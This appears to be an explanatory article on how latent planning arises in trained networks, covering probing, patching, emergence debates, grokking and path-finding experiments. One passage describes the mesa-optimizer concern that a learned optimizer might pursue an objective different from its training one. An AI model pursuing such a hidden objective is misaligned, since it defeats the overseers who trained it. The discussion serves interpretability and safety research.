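# Does Planning Inside Trained Neural Networks Appear Gradually or Suddenly?

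## Internal planning and the ways it could appear

An artificial neural network is a program that learns its behaviour through training. Engineers choose its architecture, a stack of layers with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then gradually changes the weights until the outputs score well on some task. When the trained network receives an input, each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces an output such as a move or a word. Nobody writes down the intermediate steps, so finding out what they are takes separate research.

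Programmers have long written planning into software by hand, as in chess engines that try out continuations before choosing a move. Some trained networks also compute later steps within their activations, although no one programmed them to. Researchers call this latent planning, to distinguish it from the plans that a language model writes out as text before it answers. The ability could develop gradually, becoming deeper, more reliable and useful in more situations, or it could appear suddenly.

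One example comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which normally pairs a neural network with a hand-written search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network without the search. The network takes in one position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through its 15 layers. In one of their puzzles, White wins only by sacrificing a knight. A black pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The network receives only the first position and outputs only the knight move. Yet in puzzles of this sort, the researchers could identify White's next move after the sacrifice from the activations of that pass with 92 per cent accuracy.

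### Lookahead, plan and search

Lookahead is internal computation about future steps that affects the present output. Its horizon is how many steps ahead it reaches. A plan, more specifically, is a represented sequence of future actions or, in a language model, a represented future word that shapes the words before it. Search means generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and selecting one.

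All of these can produce the same output. For example, a robot is at a fork in a small maze, where the left corridor leads to the exit by the moves left, up, up, and the right corridor ends at a wall. One program stores a table of maze pictures, each with its correct first move, so it looks up this picture and outputs "left". A second program fills in dead ends one cell at a time until a single route remains, records that route as left, up, up, and outputs the first move. It has a plan with a horizon of three, but it never holds a second route to compare with the first. A third program searches by recording both left-up-up and right-up-up, checking which one ends at the exit, and keeping that route, so it also outputs "left".

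Changing the maze can expose some lookup tables, but it cannot show that a program searches. If someone blocks the left corridor near its far end and opens the right one, a table that falls back on the most similar stored picture will still give "left", while the programs that work out a route will turn right. This does not separate the dead-end filler from the searcher, and a table with an entry for every possible maze would pass any behavioural test. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines search by internal structure, so a model that learns the correct output for each input independently can never count as a searcher, however well it performs.

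It is debatable whether filling in dead ends counts as a rudimentary search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use a definition that excludes it, because the program discards cells and never weighs one plan against another. They had a practical reason for the distinction. In a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, they found a plan that drives the agent's actions but no mechanism for comparing plans, though they had low confidence that none exists. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Evidence of lookahead is therefore not enough to show search, and for both networks the claim that they search is weaker than the claim that they look ahead.

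The question of whether planning appears gradually or suddenly grew out of a dispute about learned optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for outputs scoring well on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues called them mesa-optimizers and worried that such a network might pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. A forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objected that a network following a simple rule, such as heading for the nearest key, can look from outside as if it is searching, and that people seldom search explicitly either. One reply described a prisoner who works on his escape for an hour a day, and asked whether he is more like an inmate who plots constantly or one who never does. *Selection vs Control* proposed splitting the concept of an optimizer into two clusters, while a participant in another exchange, *What Separates an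 Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, thought it was "more like a question of degree". It would take a further argument to infer from a sudden onset that optimizers are a distinct kind of system, or from a gradual one that they lie on a continuous scale.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers cannot determine what a network computes from its behaviour alone, so they examine its activations. Their most common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. To build a probe for a maze-solving network, a researcher runs the network on several thousand mazes, records the activations h at some layer, and labels each record with the third move of the correct route. The researcher then fits a matrix W and an offset b so that softmax(Wh + b), a list of probabilities over the possible moves, gives the correct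 move a high probability. If the probe also predicts the third move accurately on new mazes, the activations contain information about that move.

An elaborate probe could still work out the route by itself, because the third move follows from the layout of the maze and the activations carry that layout. Simple probes reduce this risk, and controls help to measure it. When Jenner and colleagues trained their probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, accuracy fell to 15 per cent. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews another control, which gives the probe random labels that it can only memorize. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe can have high accuracy but low selectivity.

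None of this shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov notes in a review that researchers train the probe after the network, without reference to the network's own task. The review describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help a network with its task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

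Unused information can have ordinary origins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. It may also be present because the future output is easy to predict. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but producing them requires no planning.

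A causal intervention goes further, by changing the activations and observing whether behaviour changes as predicted. One version, amnesic probing, erases information. If w is the direction along which a probe tells two answers apart, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest. A drop in performance indicates that the network was relying on what the researcher removed.

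Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another. Suppose the maze network gives "left" a probability of 0.9 in one maze and 0.1 in a second maze that differs only in a wall near the exit. The researcher runs the network on the first maze, replaces the activations at a single location away from the altered wall with those from the second maze, and finishes the pass. If the probability of "left" drops to 0.3, the patch has reproduced (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1), or three quarters, of the difference between the mazes. The network must have stored something at that location about a distant part of the route and used it to choose the first move.

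Probes and interventions do give different results in practice. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict which way the Sokoban agent would leave each square and another to predict which way a box would move from it. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100, were 72 and 86, a modest gap. But when the researchers edited the activations to change each probe's prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match in 7 per cent of cases for the agent's directions and 49 per cent for the boxes. The agent's behaviour evidently depended mostly on its representation of the boxes, which the probe scores alone would not have shown.

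*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested language models on completing rhyming couplets, for instance after a first line ending in "fright". In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could identify the rhyming word the model would produce about eight words or word-fragments later. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In these two models, the probe detected a rhyme at the line break that had little effect on the completion, and it was perhaps there only because the model's attention had copied it.

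*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision networks that count objects. At some locations in the middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes recovered little about the count. An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path, as Barez and colleagues caution. The usual advice, stated in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is to use probes to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

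Hanna and Ameisen count a language model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both leads the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model about to call someone "an accountant" has to choose "an" over "a" before the noun, so a representation of "accountant" that tips this choice meets the standard. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar requirement. The second condition matters more because a model can represent a likely later word without that representation affecting the words before it.

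### The axes of onset

Onset is the way an ability appears along a particular axis, so calling it "sudden" means little without naming the axis. The most familiar axis is training time. Researchers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and give each copy the same test. To study model size, they compare networks of different sizes. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, examined five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Because each network is trained separately, a jump in ability between two sizes does not imply a jump during the training of either.

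Horizon and range of inputs describe what the task demands. To test the horizon, a researcher keeps the network fixed and requires it to look further ahead. Performance may decline gradually or collapse at some distance. The range of inputs is how many situations lead the network to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500, discarding those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. Their evidence therefore covers hard positions that Leela solves, and a network could easily look ahead in these while playing most of chess by rule of thumb.

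Researchers can also follow the computation behind a single decision, with the weights fixed. A future step may build up slowly from layer to layer within one pass, or become influential at a particular depth. Ma and Rui saw control over the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B shift from the last word of the line to the line break at around layer 30. The remaining axis is how much computation the network does when it is used. Taufeeque and colleagues gave their Sokoban agent thinking steps, which are extra steps of computation before it must act. The plan they read from its activations became longer and more accurate over the first few of these steps.

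On any of these axes, a researcher can measure behaviour or internal mechanisms. Barez and colleagues stress that the two need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

An invented example shows how far the axes can come apart. A network learns to choose the first move in mazes that require it to look two, four, six or eight steps ahead. At four checkpoints, researchers patch in a different later step and count the mazes in which the first move changes as predicted:

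| Training steps | 2 steps ahead | 4 steps ahead | 6 steps ahead | 8 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 92% | 71% | 48% | 26% |
| 40,000 | 94% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

In each column, the figures barely change until 20,000 training steps, and nearly all of the change comes between that checkpoint and the next. Along the bottom row, they fall steadily, by 21 to 23 percentage points for every two steps added to the horizon. A researcher who tracks two-step mazes through training will therefore report a sudden onset, while one who tests the finished network on longer and longer mazes will report a gradual decline, and neither will be mistaken. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show exactly how sudden the jump is. Copies saved every 500 steps might show a steady climb between 20,000 and 30,000.

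## Why a learned ability can look sudden or gradual

Even with closely spaced checkpoints, the shape of a learning curve depends on what the researcher counts as success. Suppose a task requires a ten-step plan and the researcher gives credit only when all ten steps are right. If a network gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it completes the plan with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the success rate from about 0.11 to 0.60.

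| Reliability per step | Whole plan correct | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

The number of wrong steps falls in a straight line as per-step reliability improves, but the success rate for whole plans stays close to zero until reliability passes about 0.7, and then climbs steeply.

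### The effect of the metric

This calculation became central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights and then rose well above chance. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring only exact answers could hide steady improvement. On six emergent tasks, they also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and found that it improved even in models whose scores were still near chance.

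Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and attributed the reported jumps mainly to the choice of metric. They noted that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the probability of getting one token (a word, word fragment or digit) right rises smoothly with model size, then the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly that probability to the power L, which produces a curve like the one in the middle column above.

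Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, all-or-nothing accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by how many token insertions, deletions or replacements each answer needed to be correct, performance improved smoothly. Small test sets had also made the improvement look more sudden, since a model with a true success rate of 0.001 will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

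For planning, the argument explains how success on long plans can rise sharply while reliability on single steps rises slowly. It doesn't explain why that reliability improves or establish whether the mechanism behind it developed gradually. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models and which is especially doubtful for a planner. A network that works out a whole route before moving may get all ten steps right or go wrong from the start. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the success rate is p, which rises only from 0.80 to 0.95. A steep rise in whole-plan success would then require an equally steep rise in the network's reliability.

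Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to rise sharply once training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticized the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below the statistic's threshold for a jump, though most people would call the last step one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported simultaneous breaks in several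 continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the published evidence for emergent abilities in language models was probably an artefact, but they did not rule out such abilities. The later results suggest that they were right about many of the published cases, but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a claimed jump as more credible if it still appears with other metrics, data subsets and prompts, and if researchers can find a matching change in the mechanism.

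### Progress that accuracy does not register

A network's error can stay flat even under a continuous metric, because the part of the network that is improving does not yet influence the output. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them, which the network must identify. With 50 bits, 3 of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess with two right positions and one wrong one does no better than a coin flip, so the score cannot be used to tell that a guess is close.

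Most networks showed no visible improvement for a long time and then learned the puzzle quickly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was not a random search that eventually got lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. How long a run took also depended mainly on the network's starting weights, and much less on which examples it was trained on.

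They explained the delay with a simplified network that they could analyse exactly. It divides the input into k groups with one relevant bit in each, adds up the weighted bits in each group and multiplies the sums. If every weight starts at 1, training changes only the weights on the relevant bits, and each of these grows according to

dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t). Suppose each group has 10,000 bits. The irrelevant ones then add noise with a typical size of 100, and a relevant weight of 2 or 10 hardly ever decides the sign of the sum. Working out the error from these equations gives:

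| Training time t | Weight on relevant bits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.996 | 250 | 2% |
| 0.998 | 500 | below 0.1% |

The weight grows smoothly from the beginning, at an increasing rate, but the error falls from 49 to 2 per cent in under 3 per cent of the training time. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of at least 3, the share of time such a network spends above 49 per cent error approaches 100 per cent as the groups get larger. For ordinary networks, where no such formula is available, they tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and saw steady change throughout the plateau.

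Similar progress occurs in a network whose algorithm researchers have worked out in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses components called attention heads to carry information between positions in the input. This one learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed success on new examples is called grokking.

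Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network represents numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. The network does this at five frequencies w and combines the results. Once the researchers knew the frequencies, they could measure how well the network did at earlier checkpoints with only those five, and how much worse it did on the training data without them.

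For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorizing and made no use of the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its ordinary training and test losses were flat, but removing the frequencies hurt its performance more and more, so the trigonometric mechanism was taking over. Test performance jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, after the network had built this mechanism. The jump came as weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed what was left of the memorized solution.

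Later work explained grokking as a competition between the memorizing and the generalizing mechanism. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted two new effects, in which a network loses an ability it had grokked or groks only partially. They also point out that measures like those of Nanda and colleagues are limited because researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not have used theirs to predict when the jump would come. To apply the same approach to a planning network, researchers would need to know how the trained network plans before looking for the beginnings of that mechanism in earlier checkpoints.

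### Abrupt skills with a smooth total

An average can also improve smoothly while its components change abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn discrete units of skill, which they called quanta. In their model, a network has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most frequently needed units first. If the k-th unit is needed in a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), then after n units the loss that further learning could still remove is proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.4, for instance, doubling the number of learned units removes about 24 per cent of that remaining loss. The total loss declines smoothly because each new unit matters to a smaller share of examples than the last.

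Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 parity puzzles that appeared in training with very different frequencies. The loss on each puzzle stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language models. In Pythia, a family of models built for studying training, the ability to predict a particular token sometimes improved at a single model size but more often improved at several. The losses on individual tokens also did not separate into solved and unsolved groups. Michaud and colleagues suggested that most tokens depend on several units. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any smooth curve.

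*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) noted that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps, and proposed an alternative in which a network learns skills one after another, like falling dominoes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objected that researchers can identify the model's units only after training, that these units often don't correspond to recognizable skills, and that the model treats them as independent.

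*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) drops the assumption that units are independent and gives them prerequisites. In this version, the time needed to learn a unit is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that require the unit and κ is its difficulty given what the network can already do. The paper's example is the function x⁸, which is hard to learn from scratch but much easier for a network that can already square numbers, since squaring x three times gives x⁸.

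In one experiment, a network learned each of 64 parity tasks abruptly but at different times, so the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for the median task. When a task needed two units, its loss fell in two stages with a plateau between them. The network learned simpler tasks first when the composite tasks built on them were only slightly more common in the training data, but when the composites were five times as common, it mostly learned them directly, as shortcuts.

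On this account, planning could appear either suddenly or gradually. If lookahead were a single unit that few training examples require, the network would learn it late, and performance would jump on those examples while the average hardly changed. If each extra step of lookahead were a separate unit, the average planning horizon would grow fairly smoothly as the network learned the units one by one. The training data also matter, because a network that often sees the same long routes might learn them as shortcuts instead of assembling them from shorter steps.

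### Differences between training runs

Plots of ability against model size usually show one trained network per size, so they leave out the effect of chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks at a given size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that mostly failed and those that mostly succeeded. A researcher who trains only one network per size could therefore see a jump just because the smaller network happened to fall in the first group and the larger one in the second.

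Suppose that failing networks score 5 per cent and successful ones 90 per cent. If the share of successful networks rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two network sizes, the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent, while the average rises only from 39 to 56 per cent. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the most common accuracy likewise rose sharply at a certain size, while the proportion of successful networks and their average accuracy both increased gradually.

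The one real threshold was in depth. Single-layer networks never managed the longer additions, however wide they were, and a group of successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. Most networks of that depth still failed, so the minimum size for the ability was well below the size at which a typical network acquired it. The split between successful and failing networks remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted digit, so the choice of metric did not create it.

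Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it further with 80 different seeds. The training text mixed news with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the text, nearly all runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all scored at about chance level or better. This is weaker evidence about abilities such as planning, because the groups differed largely in whether the model had relearned to answer in multiple-choice format.

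Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance also affects when an ability appears during training. They examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The model's probability for the correct next number stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different time in each run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did.

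At the same moment, several attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly over the input and concentrated it on the few relevant positions. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and patched them into the one just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier network could evidently already use those patterns. This differs from the modular-addition network, where the decisive mechanism grew over thousands of passes. However, most of the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so a shorter build-up could have happened between them.

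In synthetic tasks, lengthening the input made the same kind of learning abrupt instead of smooth, and biasing the attention heads towards the correct positions removed the plateau. A network that has to find the next link of a route in a long description must also attend to a few relevant places among many, so its planning might appear abruptly for the same reason.

### A proof about searching graphs

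The explanations so far apply to learned abilities in general. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved results about path-finding itself and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. In their setting, a transformer receives a starting node, a target node and a list of one-way connections between N nodes. It then writes out one node at a time using depth-first search, moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise stepping back to the node it came from. The written nodes record where the search has been, so this basic procedure does not require latent planning.

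Ma and Sojoudi constructed a two-layer transformer that can do this with a layer size that grows only as N log N. A one-layer transformer needs a layer size that grows at least as fast as N² when the graph has many connections. They measured layer size as the number of attention heads times the width times the bits of numerical precision.

Additional layers make it possible to look ahead before each written move. For every k of at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi constructed a k-layer transformer with a horizon of

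1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Before moving, it checks for each unvisited neighbour whether the target lies within 2^(k−3) steps of that neighbour. It goes to the first neighbour that passes the check, and if none does, it continues with ordinary depth-first search.

| Layers | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 17 |
| 8 | 33 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 13 | 1,025 |

The first layer organizes the list of connections, and the second records which nodes are one step away from each node. Each later layer, except the last, doubles the number of steps covered. For example, once the network has recorded which nodes are within two steps of each node, it can find those within four steps by combining the records of the nodes it can already reach. The last layer compares the result with the target and chooses the move. Wei and colleagues had suggested that a task with l sequential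 steps might need a number of layers at least proportional to l, but this task needs far fewer because the number of steps covered doubles with each layer.

The horizon grows quickly but regularly with depth, yet a particular decision can change abruptly. Suppose the search has to choose between neighbours A and B. A leads to a long dead end, and the target is four steps beyond B. The four-layer network checks only two steps beyond each neighbour, finds nothing and goes to A because A is listed first. The five-layer network checks four steps, finds the target and goes to B. A test on this graph alone would make lookahead seem to appear suddenly when the fifth layer is added.

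The construction shows what a transformer of a given depth can do if someone chooses suitable weights. It does not rule out a k-layer transformer looking further ahead by another method. It also assumes that the network's width grows with the number of nodes and that every position can attend to every other, whereas the usual language models attend only to earlier text. The check is lookahead without a plan, because it returns only yes or no and does not store a route or identify the shortest one.

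What Ma and Sojoudi proved about learning concerns only the two-layer network that writes out its search. They fixed the first layer and much of the second, and trained the parts that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. One head proposes moves forward and the other proposes moves back. The training data consisted of a single small graph and its search path under every possible relabelling of the nodes, and the weights started from specially chosen small values. For gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they proved that the network learns depth-first search and generalizes to every graph with N nodes. After a sufficiently long time t, its worst-case loss is at most

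C · (αt)^(−(N−1)/N)

where α is the learning rate and C does not depend on t. With 16 nodes, training ten times as long lowers this limit by a factor of almost nine.

A power law like this describes gradual improvement, but the network's choices can still change abruptly because it picks whichever node has the highest score. In a simulation with 16 nodes, Ma and Sojoudi tested 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. The network chose correctly in almost all of them from about t = 40. The exceptions occurred at nodes with a connection back to the node the search had just come from, and some of these exceptions lasted until about t = 20,000. Meanwhile, the weights that control the choice grew smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of time.

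The theorem describes late training, so it does not show how abruptly the ability first appears. It also does not show that gradient descent would find the deeper networks that double their horizon with each layer. Ma and Sojoudi remark that large trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics. How far ahead a trained transformer looks has to be measured in path-finding experiments.

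## Path-finding experiments with a controlled number of planning steps

Most of these experiments use star graphs, because they let a researcher set exactly how far ahead the network has to look. A star graph has a source node in the middle and k branches leading away from it, each m nodes long. The researcher chooses the end of one branch as the target, and the network has to name the first node on the way there. Here is a graph with k = 3 and m = 3:

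```
      12 --- 5 --- 31
     /
    7 --- 40 --- 22 --- 9
     \
      18 --- 3 --- 26
```

The source is 7 and the target is 9, so the correct answer is 40. The network doesn't get a drawing. It receives the connections in random order, followed by the source and the target:

```
22 9, 7 18, 12 5, 3 26, 7 40, 5 31, 40 22, 7 12, 18 3
source 7, target 9
```

One way to find the answer is to trace the branch back from the target, going from 9 to 22, then to 40, then to the source. This produces a plan without search, because there is only ever one route to consider. Another way is to follow all the branches outwards at once and keep the one that reaches 9, which would be a simple form of search.

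The network has no easier cue than lookahead, because all the branches have the same length and every graph has new random node numbers. A network that has only learned to identify the source's neighbours must guess among k equally likely answers, so it is correct with probability 1/k. Adding a node to every branch adds one step to the lookahead and changes nothing else about the problem.

### Failure under next-token prediction

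Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on up to 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape. The networks had to write out the whole route, and they were trained in the usual way for language models, predicting each node given the correct nodes before it. They learned to reproduce the routes in their training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right route only about as often as they would have by guessing.

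Bachmann and Nagarajan traced this to a shortcut. Once the network is given 40, it can find 22 by looking up the connection that starts with 40, and it can find every later node the same way. They called this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. To check that the networks relied on the shortcut, they supplied the first node of a randomly chosen branch. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the target was there. Only the first node of the route requires planning, so a network could not learn to plan from the others.

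Even small networks solved the task when the researchers reversed the routes, so that the networks wrote them from the target back to the source. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, where the network learned the nodes near the target before those near the source.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputed the idea that next-token prediction is unsuited to planning. One remedy was to keep ordinary training but randomly hide or replace some of the route's nodes. In the example above, a network that has to predict 22 without seeing 40 must work back from 9, which is part of finding 40. Networks could then learn small star graphs, but they succeeded less often as the branches grew longer and more numerous. Frydenlund concluded that the task is hard because it contains a single decision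 and no easier subproblem on which a network could practise.

### The depth ceiling

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how many steps a network can learn to look ahead when training rewards only the final answer. Their networks output only the first node, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. They trained a separate network for every combination of k and m, so no network trained on shorter branches first. They started at m = 3 because with two nodes per branch, the answer is next to the target and the network can find it with a single lookup.

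To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect performance gives 1. An accuracy of 70 per cent is a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. Xu and colleagues tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They counted a model as able to handle a depth if, for at least one of these branch counts, guessing would score that well less than once in 100,000 tries.

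The smallest network was a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs. It reached a skill of 1.00 with three planning steps on graphs with two to five branches, but its skill never exceeded 0.03 with four steps. Quadrupling the number of layers did not help, nor did widening the network or adding attention heads, and some of these changes made it worse at three steps.

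During training, accuracy on new graphs first rose to 1/k, as the network learned to name any neighbour of the source. With three planning steps, accuracy then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The loss on new graphs dropped sharply at the same time, so scoring by accuracy did not create the jump. With four steps, accuracy never made this jump. The network began to memorize its training graphs, and its loss on new ones rose. On graphs with ten branches, the small network did not even learn to name a neighbour of the source, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity and not to the depth of the task.

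They then fine-tuned five language models, which means training a finished model further on a new task. The table shows for how many of the five branch numbers each model performed above chance:

| Model | Training graphs | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
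| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The best models therefore reached five steps, two more than a network thousands of times smaller. In every case, a model either clearly beat chance, with a skill of at least 0.96, or stayed near it, with a skill between −0.11 and 0.08. The language models went through the same two phases in training as the small transformer, and they failed only after learning to name a neighbour of the source.

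### Gradual decline in prompted models

The picture changes when the models receive no training on the task. Xu and colleagues also gave several models the graphs in a prompt and told them to answer directly. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that they could not fine-tune, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Averaged over the five branch numbers, skill was as follows:

| Model and prompt | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
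|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o, three solved examples | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, three solved examples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

With three examples, GPT-5.4 was still detectably better than chance at seven steps but not at eight. The paper reports depth ceilings of seven steps for GPT-5.4 and five for fine-tuned GPT-4o. However, GPT-5.4's ability declined gradually until it was too weak to detect beyond seven steps, whereas GPT-4o's performance dropped suddenly from near-perfect to guessing beyond five. These models presumably learned this ability from text containing chains of many lengths, not from graphs of a single depth.

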